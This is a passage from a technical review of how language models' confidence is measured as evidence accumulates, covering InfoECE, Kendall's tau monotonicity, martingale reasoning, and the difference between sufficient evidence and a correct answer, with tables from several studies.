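The amount of evidence can be a poor guide to the chance of a correct answer. Li and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Some questions need three paragraphs, each supplying a fact needed to look for the next. On these, a model answered correctly 6% of the time when it saw only the first two paragraphs, but did well when it saw two paragraphs that included the last. Counting paragraphs puts all these cases at the same level, 2/3. If the model's confidence in each case equaled their average success rate, there would be no gap between confidence and accuracy at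 that level, even though the confidence would be far too high in some cases and too low in others.

Prior knowledge weakens the link further. Huang and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model answered about 60–70% of the questions in MediQ, a medical test set, from the incomplete initial description alone.

Li and colleagues measure each evidence state by its success rate instead. One could repair InfoECE by grouping answers by success rate and comparing that rate with mean confidence in each group. A constant confidence would then fail, because it would be too high where the model rarely succeeds and too low where it usually does. The test would therefore require more than calibration. It would also take a lot of computation, since Li and colleagues sampled ten answers for every state, and each model would have its own grouping.

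Several of these studies measure information turn by turn, and others measure calibration, but no one seems to have published an InfoECE with levels in bits. GUESS-style games with a closed list of cities and a table of their properties would be a good place to try it.

### Sparse levels and full ones

Ordinary ECE weights each bin by its number of answers. InfoECE weights all bins equally, so parts of a dialogue with more answers don't count for more. But this lets a few answers dominate the score. Suppose one bin has 190 answers and a gap of 0.05, and another has 10 answers and a gap of 0.45. InfoECE is 0.25, while weighting by the number of answers would give 0.07. Even if the model is calibrated and right half the time, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.12 in a bin of ten answers.

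Equal-width bins are likely to leave some levels with little data. With ten bins, the first covers levels up to 0.1, and only a dialogue with at least ten turns has a turn in that range. The first bin would include only long dialogues while the last would include every dialogue, which undermines the aim of comparing the same mix of dialogues at each stage.

Short dialogues can leave many bins empty. Questions in GRACE have about five sentences on average, and a five-sentence question has levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which fill only five of ten equal-width bins. If every question had five sentences and a program gave the empty bins a gap of 0, InfoECE would be half the average gap of the filled bins. The formula does not define accuracy or confidence for an empty bin, so researchers have to choose a rule and report it.

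Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid most of these problems, although they cannot split the many answers whose level is exactly 1. With equal-width bins, every dialogue contributes to every bin as long as there are no more bins than turns in the shortest dialogue.

Long dialogues can still carry more weight within a level. In the worked example, dialogue B supplies two of the three answers in each bin. Averaging each dialogue's answers within a level before averaging across dialogues would correct this. This correction would not change the result in the example, because the two dialogues have the same mean confidence and accuracy in each bin.

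### Scores for the standard confidence signals

Caiqi Zhang and colleagues computed InfoECE for the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on all four test sets. Each model first answered the question, and each method then gave a confidence in that answer. The table shows the results for the two Llama models, in percent. An asterisk marks a figure that is probably wrong.

| Model and source of confidence | 20Q | GUESS | GRACE | TrickMe |
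|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy** | 25.0 | 14.5 | 35.7 | 41.9 |
| Verbalized | 67.8 | 74.9 | 51.0 | 59.3 |
| Verbalized after reasoning | 63.8 | 70.3 | 45.2 | 87.7* |
| Self-consistency | 18.1 | 38.1 | 10.6 | 19.0 |
| P(True) | 69.0 | 67.1 | 50.4 | 55.6 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy** | 33.9 | 18.6 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| Verbalized | 59.6 | 65.5 | 39.1 | 47.5 |
| Verbalized after reasoning | 58.4 | 70.2 | 96.0* | 81.0* |
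| Self-consistency | 33.0 | 56.9 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| P(True) | 67.8 | 80.0 | 37.0 | 35.6 |

Verbalized confidence and P(True) did badly, with errors typically between 40% and 80% across all four models. Most of this error is overconfidence. When mean confidence exceeds accuracy at every level, InfoECE is the difference between the two averages, apart from the equal weighting of levels. On GUESS, the smaller Llama model's mean stated confidence was 87.3% and its accuracy was 14.5%. Its InfoECE was 74.9%, close to the 72.8-point difference between them.

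The same reasoning shows that the starred figures are implausible. If a model is always fully confident, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 100 percentage points minus its accuracy, so overconfidence can account for an InfoECE of at most about 52% for the larger Llama model on GRACE. The published figure is 96.04%. To reach that, the model's answers at nearly every level would have to be almost all right or almost all wrong, with confidence at the opposite extreme. Accuracy rises during these questions, so confidence would have to fall from near 1 to near 0. But the same row of the table lists a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of 0.61, which means that confidence tended to rise.

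The two starred TrickMe figures exceed their limits by about 30 and 35 points. A few other scores in the table exceed theirs by less than two points, possibly because the levels are weighted equally. All three implausible figures come from the prompt that asks for reasoning first, so an error in parsing the model's replies may have caused them. On GRACE, leaving about eight confidences at 90 instead of 0.9 would raise the score from around 40% to 96%, though this explanation is only a guess.

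The paper's appendix contains another apparent slip, probably a swap of the two Llama models. It gives the larger model an InfoECE of 66.07% for P(True) on GUESS, but the main table gives 79.97% for that model and 67.08% for the smaller one. The smaller model's mean P(True) was 80.7%, 66.1 points above its accuracy, which matches the appendix's figure for the larger model.

Of the four signals, self-consistency had the lowest error on every test set for both Llama models, although P(Sufficient) had an even lower error for the larger model on the guessing games. The smaller model was less accurate but had the lower error on all four sets, because the larger model repeated its answers much more often. In a related experiment on 20Q, the larger model's mean self-consistency was 26 points higher (65% versus 39%), while the models' accuracies differed by only 9 points.

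Cancellation could have produced these low scores. An InfoECE of 75% proves that there is a large error within levels, but one of 10.6% could come from confidences that are close to the truth or from confidences that are far too high in some cases and far too low in others. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues do not report ECE or AUROC within levels, which would distinguish the two possibilities.

For the Qwen models, that related experiment suggests a different ranking. It recorded confidence just before a test clue, so it left out the last turn of each game, where guesses are most often right. On GUESS, Qwen2.5 7B had a mean confidence of 69% when verbalized, 70% by self-consistency and 40% by P(True), against an accuracy of 13% over all turns. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 76%, 70% and 52%, against an accuracy of 16%. P(True) was thus the least overconfident method for both Qwen models on GUESS,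 but the most overconfident for the larger Llama model.

All four models date from 2024, and no InfoECE scores seem to exist for newer ones. Li and colleagues' results for Kimi K2.6 allow a rough comparison. They asked the model for the probability that it could answer correctly, then computed the mean squared difference between this probability and its success rate. However the answers are grouped, the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, cannot exceed the square root of that figure. On MuSiQue, where the model succeeded 43% of the time, this limit is 42 percentage points. The larger Llama model's verbalized confidence had an InfoECE of 39% on GRACE, at a similar accuracy, so these figures do not show whether newer models do better.

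## Whether confidence should rise with each piece of evidence

Because InfoECE uses only the averages at each level, it does not show whether confidence climbs steadily within a game or jumps up and down. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, monotonicity: as useful information arrives, confidence should typically not fall from one turn to the next. (Tran attributes this requirement to InfoECE itself, but InfoECE does not enforce it.)

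A general rule that confidence must rise with each piece of evidence conflicts with probability theory, because good evidence should sometimes make a player less confident. The rule is nearly right for some kinds of evidence.

### Kendall's tau

Caiqi Zhang and colleagues measure monotonicity with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between confidence and turn number. Take every pair of turns in a dialogue $d$ with $L_d$ turns. A pair is concordant if confidence is higher at the later turn and discordant if it is lower. If there are $N_{\text{con}}$ concordant and $N_{\text{dis}}$ discordant pairs, then

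$$\tau^{(d)} = \frac{N_{\text{con}} - N_{\text{dis}}}{L_d(L_d-1)/2}.$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. For example, confidences of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 form six pairs. Only the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and −1 if it falls at every turn. The score for a test set is the average tau over its dialogues.

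Ties add nothing to the numerator but stay in the denominator, which pulls tau towards 0. Confidences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 never fall, so they meet the requirement, but three of the six pairs are ties and tau is only 0.5. This penalizes coarse scores, such as verbalized confidence in round numbers or self-consistency computed from 20 samples.

Kendall's tau also penalises a confidence signal that correctly stays flat. Suppose the clues in a seven-turn city game don't narrow the possible answers to one until the last turn. A perfect detector of that moment would report 0 six times and then 1. Six of the 21 pairs of turns would be concordant and the other 15 would be tied, giving a tau of 0.29.

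Because tau depends only on order, a rise of 0.01 counts as much as a rise of 0.5. A program that added 0.01 to its confidence at every turn without reading the clues would have a tau of 1.

### Current answers and reference answers

The score has two versions. The first uses the model's confidence in whatever it answers at each turn, so the claim being scored can change from "Chiang Mai" to "Bogor" partway through a game. The second uses the model's confidence in the reference answer throughout, so the researchers ask how confident it is in "Bogor" even when it has just guessed something else. Only someone who knows the reference answer can compute the second version.

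The table gives both versions in percent, averaged over the four Llama and Qwen models.

| Source of confidence | All four sets, current answer | All four sets, reference answer | GUESS, current answer | GUESS, reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 43 | 58 | 23 | 39 |
| Verbalized after reasoning | 53 | 59 | 48 | 46 |
| Self-consistency | 34 | 62 | 15 | 60 |
| P(True) | 47 | 62 | 25 | 43 |
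| P(Sufficient) | 61 | 80 | 71 | 82 |

Individual results vary widely around the averages. For current answers on GUESS, tau runs from −6.6 for the smaller Llama model's verbalized confidence to 83.8 for the larger Qwen model's P(Sufficient). The larger Llama model scored 2.6 on self-consistency and 3.3 on P(True). If confidence had no trend, chance would typically move the average tau over 223 seven-turn games about 2 points from zero, so neither figure is good evidence of a rise.

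Tau was higher for the reference answer in 74 of the 80 combinations of model, test set and signal. All six exceptions involve verbalized confidence. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues take the general pattern as a sign that models can partly recognise when the hints fit the correct answer.

In the self-consistency row, confidence in the reference answer is the share of samples that name it, which is the success rate. The row's tau of 62 therefore describes how steadily the models' measured chance of answering correctly rose. A confidence that matched this success rate at every turn would also score 62, well short of 100. P(Sufficient) scored 80, so it rose more steadily than the success rate did. Ties may account for part of the difference, because the success rates at two turns tie at zero when no sample names the right city at either turn.

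### Confidence in a fixed claim

Take a fixed claim, such as "the secret city is Bogor", and let $q_t$ be its probability given everything the player has seen by stage $t$. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner use the term "sequential calibration" for forecasts that equal this probability at every stage. Such forecasts satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1} \mid \text{evidence at stage } t] = q_t.$$

A sequence of confidences is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. If a player has a confidence of 0.3 in the answer "Bogor" but expects it to average 0.5 after the next clue, the present evidence already justifies 0.5, and 0.3 is too low.

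A helpful Hinter does not change this. The player may know that the next clue will point towards the secret city, but doesn't know which city that is. Confidence in Bogor should tend to rise if Bogor is the secret city and fall if it isn't, and these changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

The martingale property restricts the average change in confidence, not its direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) states that a rational agent cannot tell in advance whether its confidence will rise or fall next. This is slightly too strong, because an agent can rightly expect a small rise most of the time if a rare large fall balances it. The paper's statistical test, which comes from *Martingale Score* (2025), does assess the average change.

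### A test result that should lower confidence

The requirement that confidence rise usually applies to the best current answer, which can change. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has either disease A, with probability 0.8, or disease B, with probability 0.2. A blood test is positive in 10% of patients with A and 90% of patients with B. The table shows what happens on average to 100 such patients.

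| | Patients | With A | With B | Best diagnosis | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 80 | 20 | A | 0.80 |
| Positive result | 26 | 8 | 18 | B | 0.69 |
| Negative result | 74 | 72 | 2 | A | 0.97 |

Confidence in the best diagnosis falls to 0.69 in 26% of cases, rises to 0.97 in the other 74%, and averages 0.90. Confidence in disease A, a fixed claim, falls to 0.31 in the same 26% of cases and rises to 0.97 in the rest. Its average stays at 0.80, as the martingale property requires, even though confidence rises nearly three times as often as it falls.

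Confidence in the best answer cannot fall on average, because the best answer after any clue is at least as probable as the earlier favourite, whose probability does not change on average. But confidence may have to fall in a particular case. In this example, it falls when a positive result changes the diagnosis from A to B, which is also when the test is most useful. Among the 26 patients with a positive result, switching to B raises the number of correct diagnoses from eight to 18.

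The doctor's confidence is perfectly calibrated before and after the test, so ECE is 0 at both stages and InfoECE is also 0. But tau is 1 for 74 patients and −1 for 26, so it averages only 0.48.

Suppose a second doctor makes the same diagnoses but reports a confidence of 0.8 before the test and 0.9 after it, whatever the result. ECE and InfoECE are again 0, and tau is 1. The second doctor therefore meets both of Caiqi Zhang and colleagues' requirements perfectly, even though the reported confidence depends only on whether the test has taken place. The first doctor does better on other metrics. After the test, the first doctor has a Brier score of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.80, while the second has a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.50.

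Even a collapse from very high confidence can be consistent with calibration. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner calculated how often the eventual loser of a contest should have had a 90% chance of winning at some point. This should happen in about 11% of contests if the forecasts are sequentially calibrated and move without jumps, and the favourite starts at 90% or below.

### Why confidence in the true answer rises

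Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, imagine two people, Alice and Carroll. Alice does not know whether a claim is true and updates her confidence correctly when a signal arrives. Carroll knows the claim is true and tries to predict how Alice's confidence will change. Alice expects no change on average, while Carroll expects a rise, because signals that favour the claim are more common when it is true.

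The proof is short. Let $p$ be Alice's present confidence and $q(s)$ her confidence after signal $s$, which has overall probability $P(s)$. By Bayes' rule, the signal's probability when the claim is true is $P(s)\,q(s)/p$. Carroll's expectation is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{claim true}] = \sum_s P(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{p}\,q(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{p} \ge \frac{p^2}{p} = p.$$

The inequality holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. The two sides are equal only if the signal carries no information about the claim. Hart and Rinott credit this result to earlier work, including a 2014 paper by Francetich and Kreps, but report that none of the colleagues they asked knew of it.

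In the medical example, average confidence in A rises from 0.80 to 0.91 among patients who have A, and average confidence in B rises from 0.20 to 0.63 among patients who have B. Confidence in the true disease rises for 90 patients and falls for 10, so its tau is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for confidence in the current diagnosis.

Correct updating produces the same kind of gap that Caiqi Zhang and colleagues found between reference and current answers, so their finding does not necessarily mean that models recognise the truth better than their guesses suggest.

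As evidence accumulates, confidence in a false answer falls on average if there are only two candidates, but it can rise if there are three or more. Suppose Bogor, Chiang Mai and Lima are equally likely, and the secret city is Bogor. The clue "Southeast Asia" rules out Lima and raises confidence in Chiang Mai from 1/3 to 1/2.

In the longer *Posterior Probabilities* paper, Hart and Rinott (2022) show that average confidence in a false claim can rise and fall many times, even when the evidence is a series of coin tosses. If the evidence can distinguish the claim from the truth, confidence in the claim eventually approaches 0. A model that grows more confident in Chiang Mai over several clues and then abruptly drops it may therefore have updated correctly after every clue.

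### When tau is a fair test

Caiqi Zhang and colleagues require monotonicity in a controlled setting, where the Hinter has to give useful clues and they keep only successful games. They do not propose it as a rule for every conversation.

That selection strengthens the case for requiring confidence to rise, but mainly for confidence in the reference answer. If a study kept only the 90 patients whose final diagnosis was right, confidence in the true disease would rise for all of them, giving a tau of 1. Confidence in the current diagnosis would still fall for the 18 patients whose diagnosis correctly changed from A to B, giving a tau of only 0.60.

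Whether confidence should rise also depends on the kind of clue. Lei and Cooper (2026) show in *Elicitation Matters* that if observations only rule out candidates, the set of remaining candidates cannot grow. The city game is close to this case. If the player knows which cities fit each clue, and the choice of clue gives nothing further away, each clue removes some cities and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. The secret city is never removed, so confidence in it should never fall. Confidence in a wrong guess should fall only when a clue rules it out.

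When a clue rules out the favourite, confidence in the best answer can drop even though the player knows more and fewer candidates remain. If Bangkok has probability 0.7 and three smaller cities have 0.1 each, a clue that excludes Bangkok leaves the three cities at 1/3 each, so the player's confidence in their best guess should fall from 0.7 to 1/3.

Lei and Cooper observed a dip of this kind in language models. They gave the models points on an unknown curve, one at a time, and had them predict its values elsewhere. Confidence, measured from token probabilities, fell and then recovered. The dip came earlier when the most informative points came first.

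Lei and Cooper attribute the dip to the model revising its beliefs, since the set of curves that fit the points could not have grown. Such a revision may be correct, because confidence should fall when a point rules out the curve the model had rated most likely. In the same experiment, the models could make different final predictions when given the same points in a different order, which is a clearer sign of faulty updating.

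In medicine, evidence usually makes an answer more or less likely without ruling anything out. The same is true in quizbowl when a player is unsure whether a clue fits. In these cases, confidence in the true answer can reasonably fall, as it did for ten of the 100 patients.

A model's chance of success can also fall when it receives useful but incomplete evidence. Tran cites Lathkar's finding that, on questions requiring several facts, confirming one intermediate fact can increase the rate of confident wrong answers before the complete evidence reduces it. Tau would reward a rise in confidence at that stage. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring confidence to rise and fall with the success rate.

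Tau for the reference answer is therefore a fair test when clues only eliminate candidates, the model correctly identifies which candidates fit, and ties are rare. For the model's current answers in such games, a fairer version would compare only turns with the same answer. It would still penalise a loss of confidence in a guess that fits every clue, but not a drop when the model justifiably changes its answer.

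Even this version can penalise correct updating when the evidence is probabilistic. If the blood test were positive in 30% of patients with A and 60% of patients with B, a positive result would lower the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.67, although A would remain the best diagnosis. A model's tau should therefore be compared with the tau that correct updating would produce on the same cases, which may be well below 1. A model that scored higher would be raising its confidence more consistently than the evidence justified.

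## Telling sufficient evidence apart from a correct answer

The calibration scores described so far all compare confidence with whether an answer is right. A system that can ask for more evidence also has to judge whether it already has enough. Being right and having enough evidence are different, because a player can name Bogor by luck while the clues still fit other cities, or name the wrong city when the clues fit only Bogor.

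*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an answer can be correct or incorrect whether or not the evidence is sufficient. The question is which country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. If Ali does live in France, then "France" is the correct answer with either text, and any other country is incorrect.

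| Evidence | Model answers "France" | Model answers "United States" |
|---|---|---|
| "Ali lives in Paris" (insufficient) | Right, by a good guess | Wrong, but the text allows it |
| The same, plus the train journey (sufficient) | Right, with support | Wrong, despite having enough evidence |

A score based on correctness is the same for both answers in the "France" column. It is also the same for the two wrong answers, even though more text could correct the first and the second is a failure to use the text the model already has.

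### Right answers without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues studied retrieval systems, which search for documents and give them to a language model along with the question. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer. That answer need not match the reference answer, so a page that gives the wrong birthplace for someone still counts as sufficient for the question of where that person was born. This makes it possible to judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, as a system in use would have to.

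They labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand and used them to test automatic labellers. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels when the prompt included one worked example, and with 87% without one. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched 81% of the labels. They then had Gemini label three larger question sets and compared the accuracy of four models with sufficient and insufficient text. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of right answers with sufficient text, then with insufficient text.

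| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89 / 41 | 83 / 50 | 68 / 49 |
| GPT-4o | 89 / 44 | 83 / 61 | 72 / 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 / 33 | 74 / 40 | 67 / 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28 / 7 | 23 / 10 | 64 / 38 |

The three larger models correctly answered between a third and three fifths of the questions with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that the models had already learned many of the answers in training. Other questions had few possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members, or required one missing fact that the model could supply.

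Some of these texts were probably sufficient. The MuSiQue questions come from a subset designed to be answerable from the paragraphs supplied, yet Gemini labelled the text insufficient for 55% of them. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, tested the same labelling method with GPT-4o on questions from this subset, after removing the supporting paragraphs for some of them, and found that about 35% of the labels were wrong. On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, where mislabelling should be less common, the models were right 8% to 23% of the time with insufficient text. Those questions were also chosen to depend on the text, so the rate of correct answers with insufficient text for ordinary questions may lie between the two sets of figures.

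Sufficient text did not guarantee a right answer either. On the hand-labelled pairs with sufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 14% of the questions wrong and Gemma got 25% wrong. Sometimes the text contradicted the reference answer, and sometimes the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic.

### P(Sufficient)

Caiqi Zhang and colleagues designed P(Sufficient) to give low confidence to a lucky guess. After the model has guessed, they show it the clues again and ask whether the clues alone "sufficiently entail that the correct answer is exactly" the guess. Option A is yes, and option B is no, which covers clues that are insufficient, allow other answers or contradict the guess. The confidence is the probability the model gives to "A" as its next token.

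P(True) uses the same method, but the question is only whether the proposed answer is true or false. If four cities fit the clues equally well, P(True) should be 0.25 for each and P(Sufficient) should be 0. When only Bogor fits the clues, both should be 1 for Bogor.

Both should also be 0 if the clues leave only Bogor and the model has guessed Chiang Mai. The evidence is then sufficient, but it contradicts the guess. An ideal P(Sufficient) is therefore 1 only when the answer is right and the evidence is sufficient. A low value alone does not distinguish inadequate clues from a wrong guess.

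The table gives InfoECE in percent, for P(Sufficient) first and self-consistency second.

| Model | 20Q | GUESS | GRACE | TrickMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1 / 18.1 | 35.2 / 38.1 | 23.8 / 10.6 | 33.7 / 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.1 / 33.0 | 5.3 / 56.9 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 23.2 / 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.6 / 45.4 | 26.6 / 50.5 | 28.7 / 32.8 | 35.3 / 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.9 / 45.7 | 28.3 / 68.9 | 32.9 / 32.4 | 32.4 / 36.5 |

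The best results came from the larger Llama model on the guessing games, with errors of 13.05% on 20Q and 5.27% on GUESS. P(Sufficient) beat self-consistency on GUESS for all four models. Self-consistency had the lower error in seven of the 16 model-dataset pairs, including three of the four for the smaller Llama model and three of the four on TrickMe. In two of the seven, the difference was less than a percentage point.

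Always reporting a confidence of 0 would be a hard baseline to beat on the guessing games, because the models were seldom right. Its InfoECE would roughly equal the model's accuracy, which was 25% to 34% on 20Q and 13% to 19% on GUESS. P(Sufficient) did worse than this baseline on both games for every model except the larger Llama.

The paper's appendix attributes the low scores to the smaller Llama model instead, probably because of the same swap that affects its P(True) figures. The larger model's P(Sufficient) averaged 34.8% on 20Q, where its accuracy was 33.9%. This small gap fits the main table's error of 13% much better than the appendix's 40%.

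P(Sufficient) also depends on how the clues are presented. When Caiqi Zhang and colleagues replaced the dialogue in 20Q with a short summary of the same clues, the larger Llama model's average fell from 34.8% to 15.3%, while its accuracy hardly changed. For the smaller Qwen model, the average fell from 63% to 13%. A summary can lose a detail that matters, but the stable accuracy suggests that this was rare. Most of the fall must then come from the change of format. (Adding empty turns to the dialogue is a separate test.)

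### Two definitions of sufficiency

P(Sufficient) is based on identifiability, the condition that the evidence leaves only one possible answer, whereas Li and colleagues measure sufficiency by a model's success rate. Before the model has produced an answer, they prompt it to say whether the information is sufficient "for you to answer the task correctly".

Evidence can identify the answer without the model getting it right, or the reverse. One of Li and colleagues' questions asks when the party that Alaska usually supports took control of the body that sets the rules of the US House and Senate. Three paragraphs together identify the answer by giving the party as the Republicans, the body as the Senate and the date as January 2015. Even with all three, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly in only two of ten attempts. Conversely, the text "Ali lives in Paris" does not identify the country, but a model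 that always answers "France" would have a success rate of 1.

The argument for the success rate is that a system should decide whether to answer based on its chance of being right, not on whether the evidence excludes every alternative. For example, it would be wasteful to keep asking which Paris Ali lives in if the Paris in such texts is nearly always the one in France. Li and colleagues also object that a yes-or-no label can't represent partly informative evidence and ignores differences between models. On the same medical exam cases, the average success rate was 0.44 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.71 for Kimi K2.6.

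Identifiability is more useful than a success rate when an answer has to be justified. A doctor who names the right disease from a hunch may still need to order a test that rules out the others. Because an identifiability label describes the evidence, a researcher can often assign it without knowing the reference answer and can reuse it for every model, whereas a success rate applies only to the model that was tested.

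The success rate also depends on which answer is correct. Suppose four cities fit the clues equally well and a model always names Chiang Mai. Its success rate is 1 if the secret city is Chiang Mai and 0 if it is any of the other three. The clues are identical in all four cases, so the best confidence the model can report is 0.25, its average success rate across them.

Identifiability also has a weakness, because it depends on how much background knowledge is assumed. The aria "Un bel dì" identifies *Madama Butterfly* only to someone who knows which opera it comes from. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues class such quizbowl questions as fully specified from the first clue, yet in P(Sufficient) the model is instructed to use only the information provided. Joren and colleagues would call the clue insufficient, because their definition excludes specialised knowledge that the text does not supply. Whether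 a text is sufficient can also depend on how exact the answer must be. In one benchmark that Jain and Garimella used, a question is when a chief executive will resign, and the text gives the date as "next year". The benchmark counts the text as insufficient because it requires an exact date, but their method accepted it.

How to score sufficiency depends on how it is defined. Under Li and colleagues' definition, confidence that the evidence is sufficient is the same as confidence, before answering, that the answer will be right, so it should be scored against correctness. Correctness is not the right measure if sufficiency is defined as identifiability.

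### Why correctness is the wrong yardstick for identifiability

Suppose the clues in a game leave four equally likely cities, then two, then one. The player guesses one of the remaining cities and reports both confidence that the guess is correct and confidence that the evidence is sufficient.

| Cities left | Chance that the guess is right | Perfect answer confidence | Perfect sufficiency confidence |
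|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With four cities left, a quarter of guesses are right, so a player who correctly reports 0 confidence that the evidence is sufficient is scored as underconfident by 0.25 if the score is based on correctness. With two left, the gap is 0.5. Over many such games, InfoECE would average the gaps of 0.25, 0.5 and 0 to give 0.25. A player who reported 0.25, 0.5 and 1 would score 0, even though their confidence in sufficiency should have been 0 at the first two stages.

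This penalty has a simple form for P(Sufficient). Let $z_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is right and $s_j$ be 1 if the evidence behind it is sufficient. A perfect P(Sufficient) equals $s_j z_j$, so at an information level with $n$ answers it falls short of accuracy by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j - s_j z_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j(1-s_j).$$

This is the share of answers that are correct without sufficient evidence. As it rises, a perfect judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient scores worse when measured against correctness.

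Conversely, a good score may be a coincidence. Suppose the evidence is sufficient in 20 of 100 games, and a system reports a sufficiency confidence of 1 in those games and 0 in the rest. It guesses correctly in 20 games, all of them among the other 80. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.2, so InfoECE is 0 at this level, although the system was confident only in games where it guessed wrong.

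The published figures for 20Q suggest that a low InfoECE for P(Sufficient) is weak evidence that a model can judge sufficiency. At the last turn of each of the 226 games, the Guesser reported that no other answer fitted. If the evidence was sufficient only at those turns, it was sufficient at 12% of the 1,848 turns. The larger Llama model's P(Sufficient) averaged 35%, close to its accuracy of 34%. On average, it was about right as a confidence in the answer but, under that assumption, at least 22 percentage points too high as a judgement of sufficiency.

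A perfect P(Sufficient) would have had a worse InfoECE than the model's, roughly 22% compared with 13%. The model gave about 626 right answers, of which at most 226 can have come at a last turn. The other 400 or more, 22% of all turns, came before the evidence was sufficient, so a perfect P(Sufficient) would have been 0 for each of them. This calculation relies on the Guesser, which may have been late to identify that only one answer remained. But the evidence would have to be sufficient at nearly three times as many turns to account for an average of 35%.

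### Two labels, two confidences, two errors

The remedy is to give every stage two labels, one for whether the answer is right and one for whether the evidence is sufficient. The system reports a separate confidence for each, and a researcher can then compute ECE@T twice, comparing each confidence with its own label. The player in the table would score 0 on both at every stage.

The sufficiency question should not mention the model's guess. "Do these clues leave only one possible city?" has the same correct answer whether the model guessed Bogor or Chiang Mai, so a wrong guess no longer lowers the target. For yes-or-no labels, the researcher also has to decide in advance how strict to be and what background knowledge to allow, such as any fact from a given table of cities.

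With such a table, a program can compute the label by counting the cities that fit. For questions that combine several documents, the researcher can delete a document the answer depends on, after checking that no other document supplies the same fact. Jain and Garimella also removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without any text, which cut HotpotQA from 7,405 questions to 2,291. This filter matters less if sufficiency has its own label, because a correct answer from memory is then no longer treated as evidence that the text was sufficient.

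Every stage should include both sufficient and insufficient cases. If every game becomes sufficient only at its last turn, a judge can score well by recognising the end of a game. Games that never become solvable would help, though Caiqi Zhang and colleagues discarded them. A study should also report AUROC for the sufficiency labels, because a judge that always gives the same confidence can again have an ECE of 0.

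A system can use the two confidences together to decide what to do next. If both are low, it should ask for another clue. If the evidence is probably sufficient but confidence in the answer is low, another clue may add little, and the system should recheck its reasoning or pass the case to a stronger model. If the system is confident in an answer that the evidence does not establish, whether it should answer depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone needs a justification.

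Joren and colleagues found some benefit from combining the model's confidence with a yes-or-no label for whether the evidence was sufficient. They fitted a logistic regression that used both to predict wrong answers, then had the system abstain when the predicted risk was high. For Gemma on HotpotQA, accuracy on the answered questions was more than 10% higher than with confidence alone when the system answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk. On MuSiQue, the fitted weight on Gemma's sufficiency label was 0, so the label made no difference.

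Existing confidence signals are poor substitutes for a separate score of confidence that the evidence is sufficient. If four cities fit the evidence and a model always names the same one, its self-consistency is 1, as if only one city were possible. If it spreads its guesses evenly, its self-consistency is 0.25, but a model that knew nothing could also score 0.25 when the evidence was sufficient. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found both kinds of error. Questions with several valid answers raised uncertainty scores even when the model knew the answers, while ambiguous questions could lower them because the model settled on one interpretation. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore measure ambiguity from a question's possible interpretations instead of from variation in the answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*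 (2026), a separate classifier for ambiguous questions improved error prediction even when added to a combination of several uncertainty scores.

### Studies that score sufficiency directly

Some researchers have scored sufficiency predictions against sufficiency labels, but mostly for fixed inputs. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether confidence in sufficiency is calibrated. It uses the Brier score to compare the predicted probability that a passage answers a question with a label for whether it does, regardless of what the model answers. Each question has only one passage, so the study does not test whether the probability stays calibrated as evidence accumulates.

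Jain and Garimella use accuracy to score yes-or-no judgements of whether a text is sufficient. Their method asks a small Llama model five times what information is missing, picks the most typical reply, and has GPT-4o check whether the text really lacks that information. On a version of MuSiQue with unanswerable questions, it was 72% accurate, compared with 59% for Joren and colleagues' method. On FaithEval it was 58% accurate, compared with 78% for the older method, but a stricter checking prompt raised this to 90%. All the FaithEval questions they used have insufficient texts, so always answering "insufficient" would score 100%. The gain from the stricter prompt may therefore reflect strictness more than better judgement.

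The same small model sometimes gave opposite verdicts on one text. One question was how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the text reported that the tour had lifted the band's earnings to $43.1 million. The model once judged this text sufficient and once judged it insufficient because the figure might include other income. The share of "sufficient" verdicts on a text could serve as a confidence score, but Jain and Garimella did not test its calibration.

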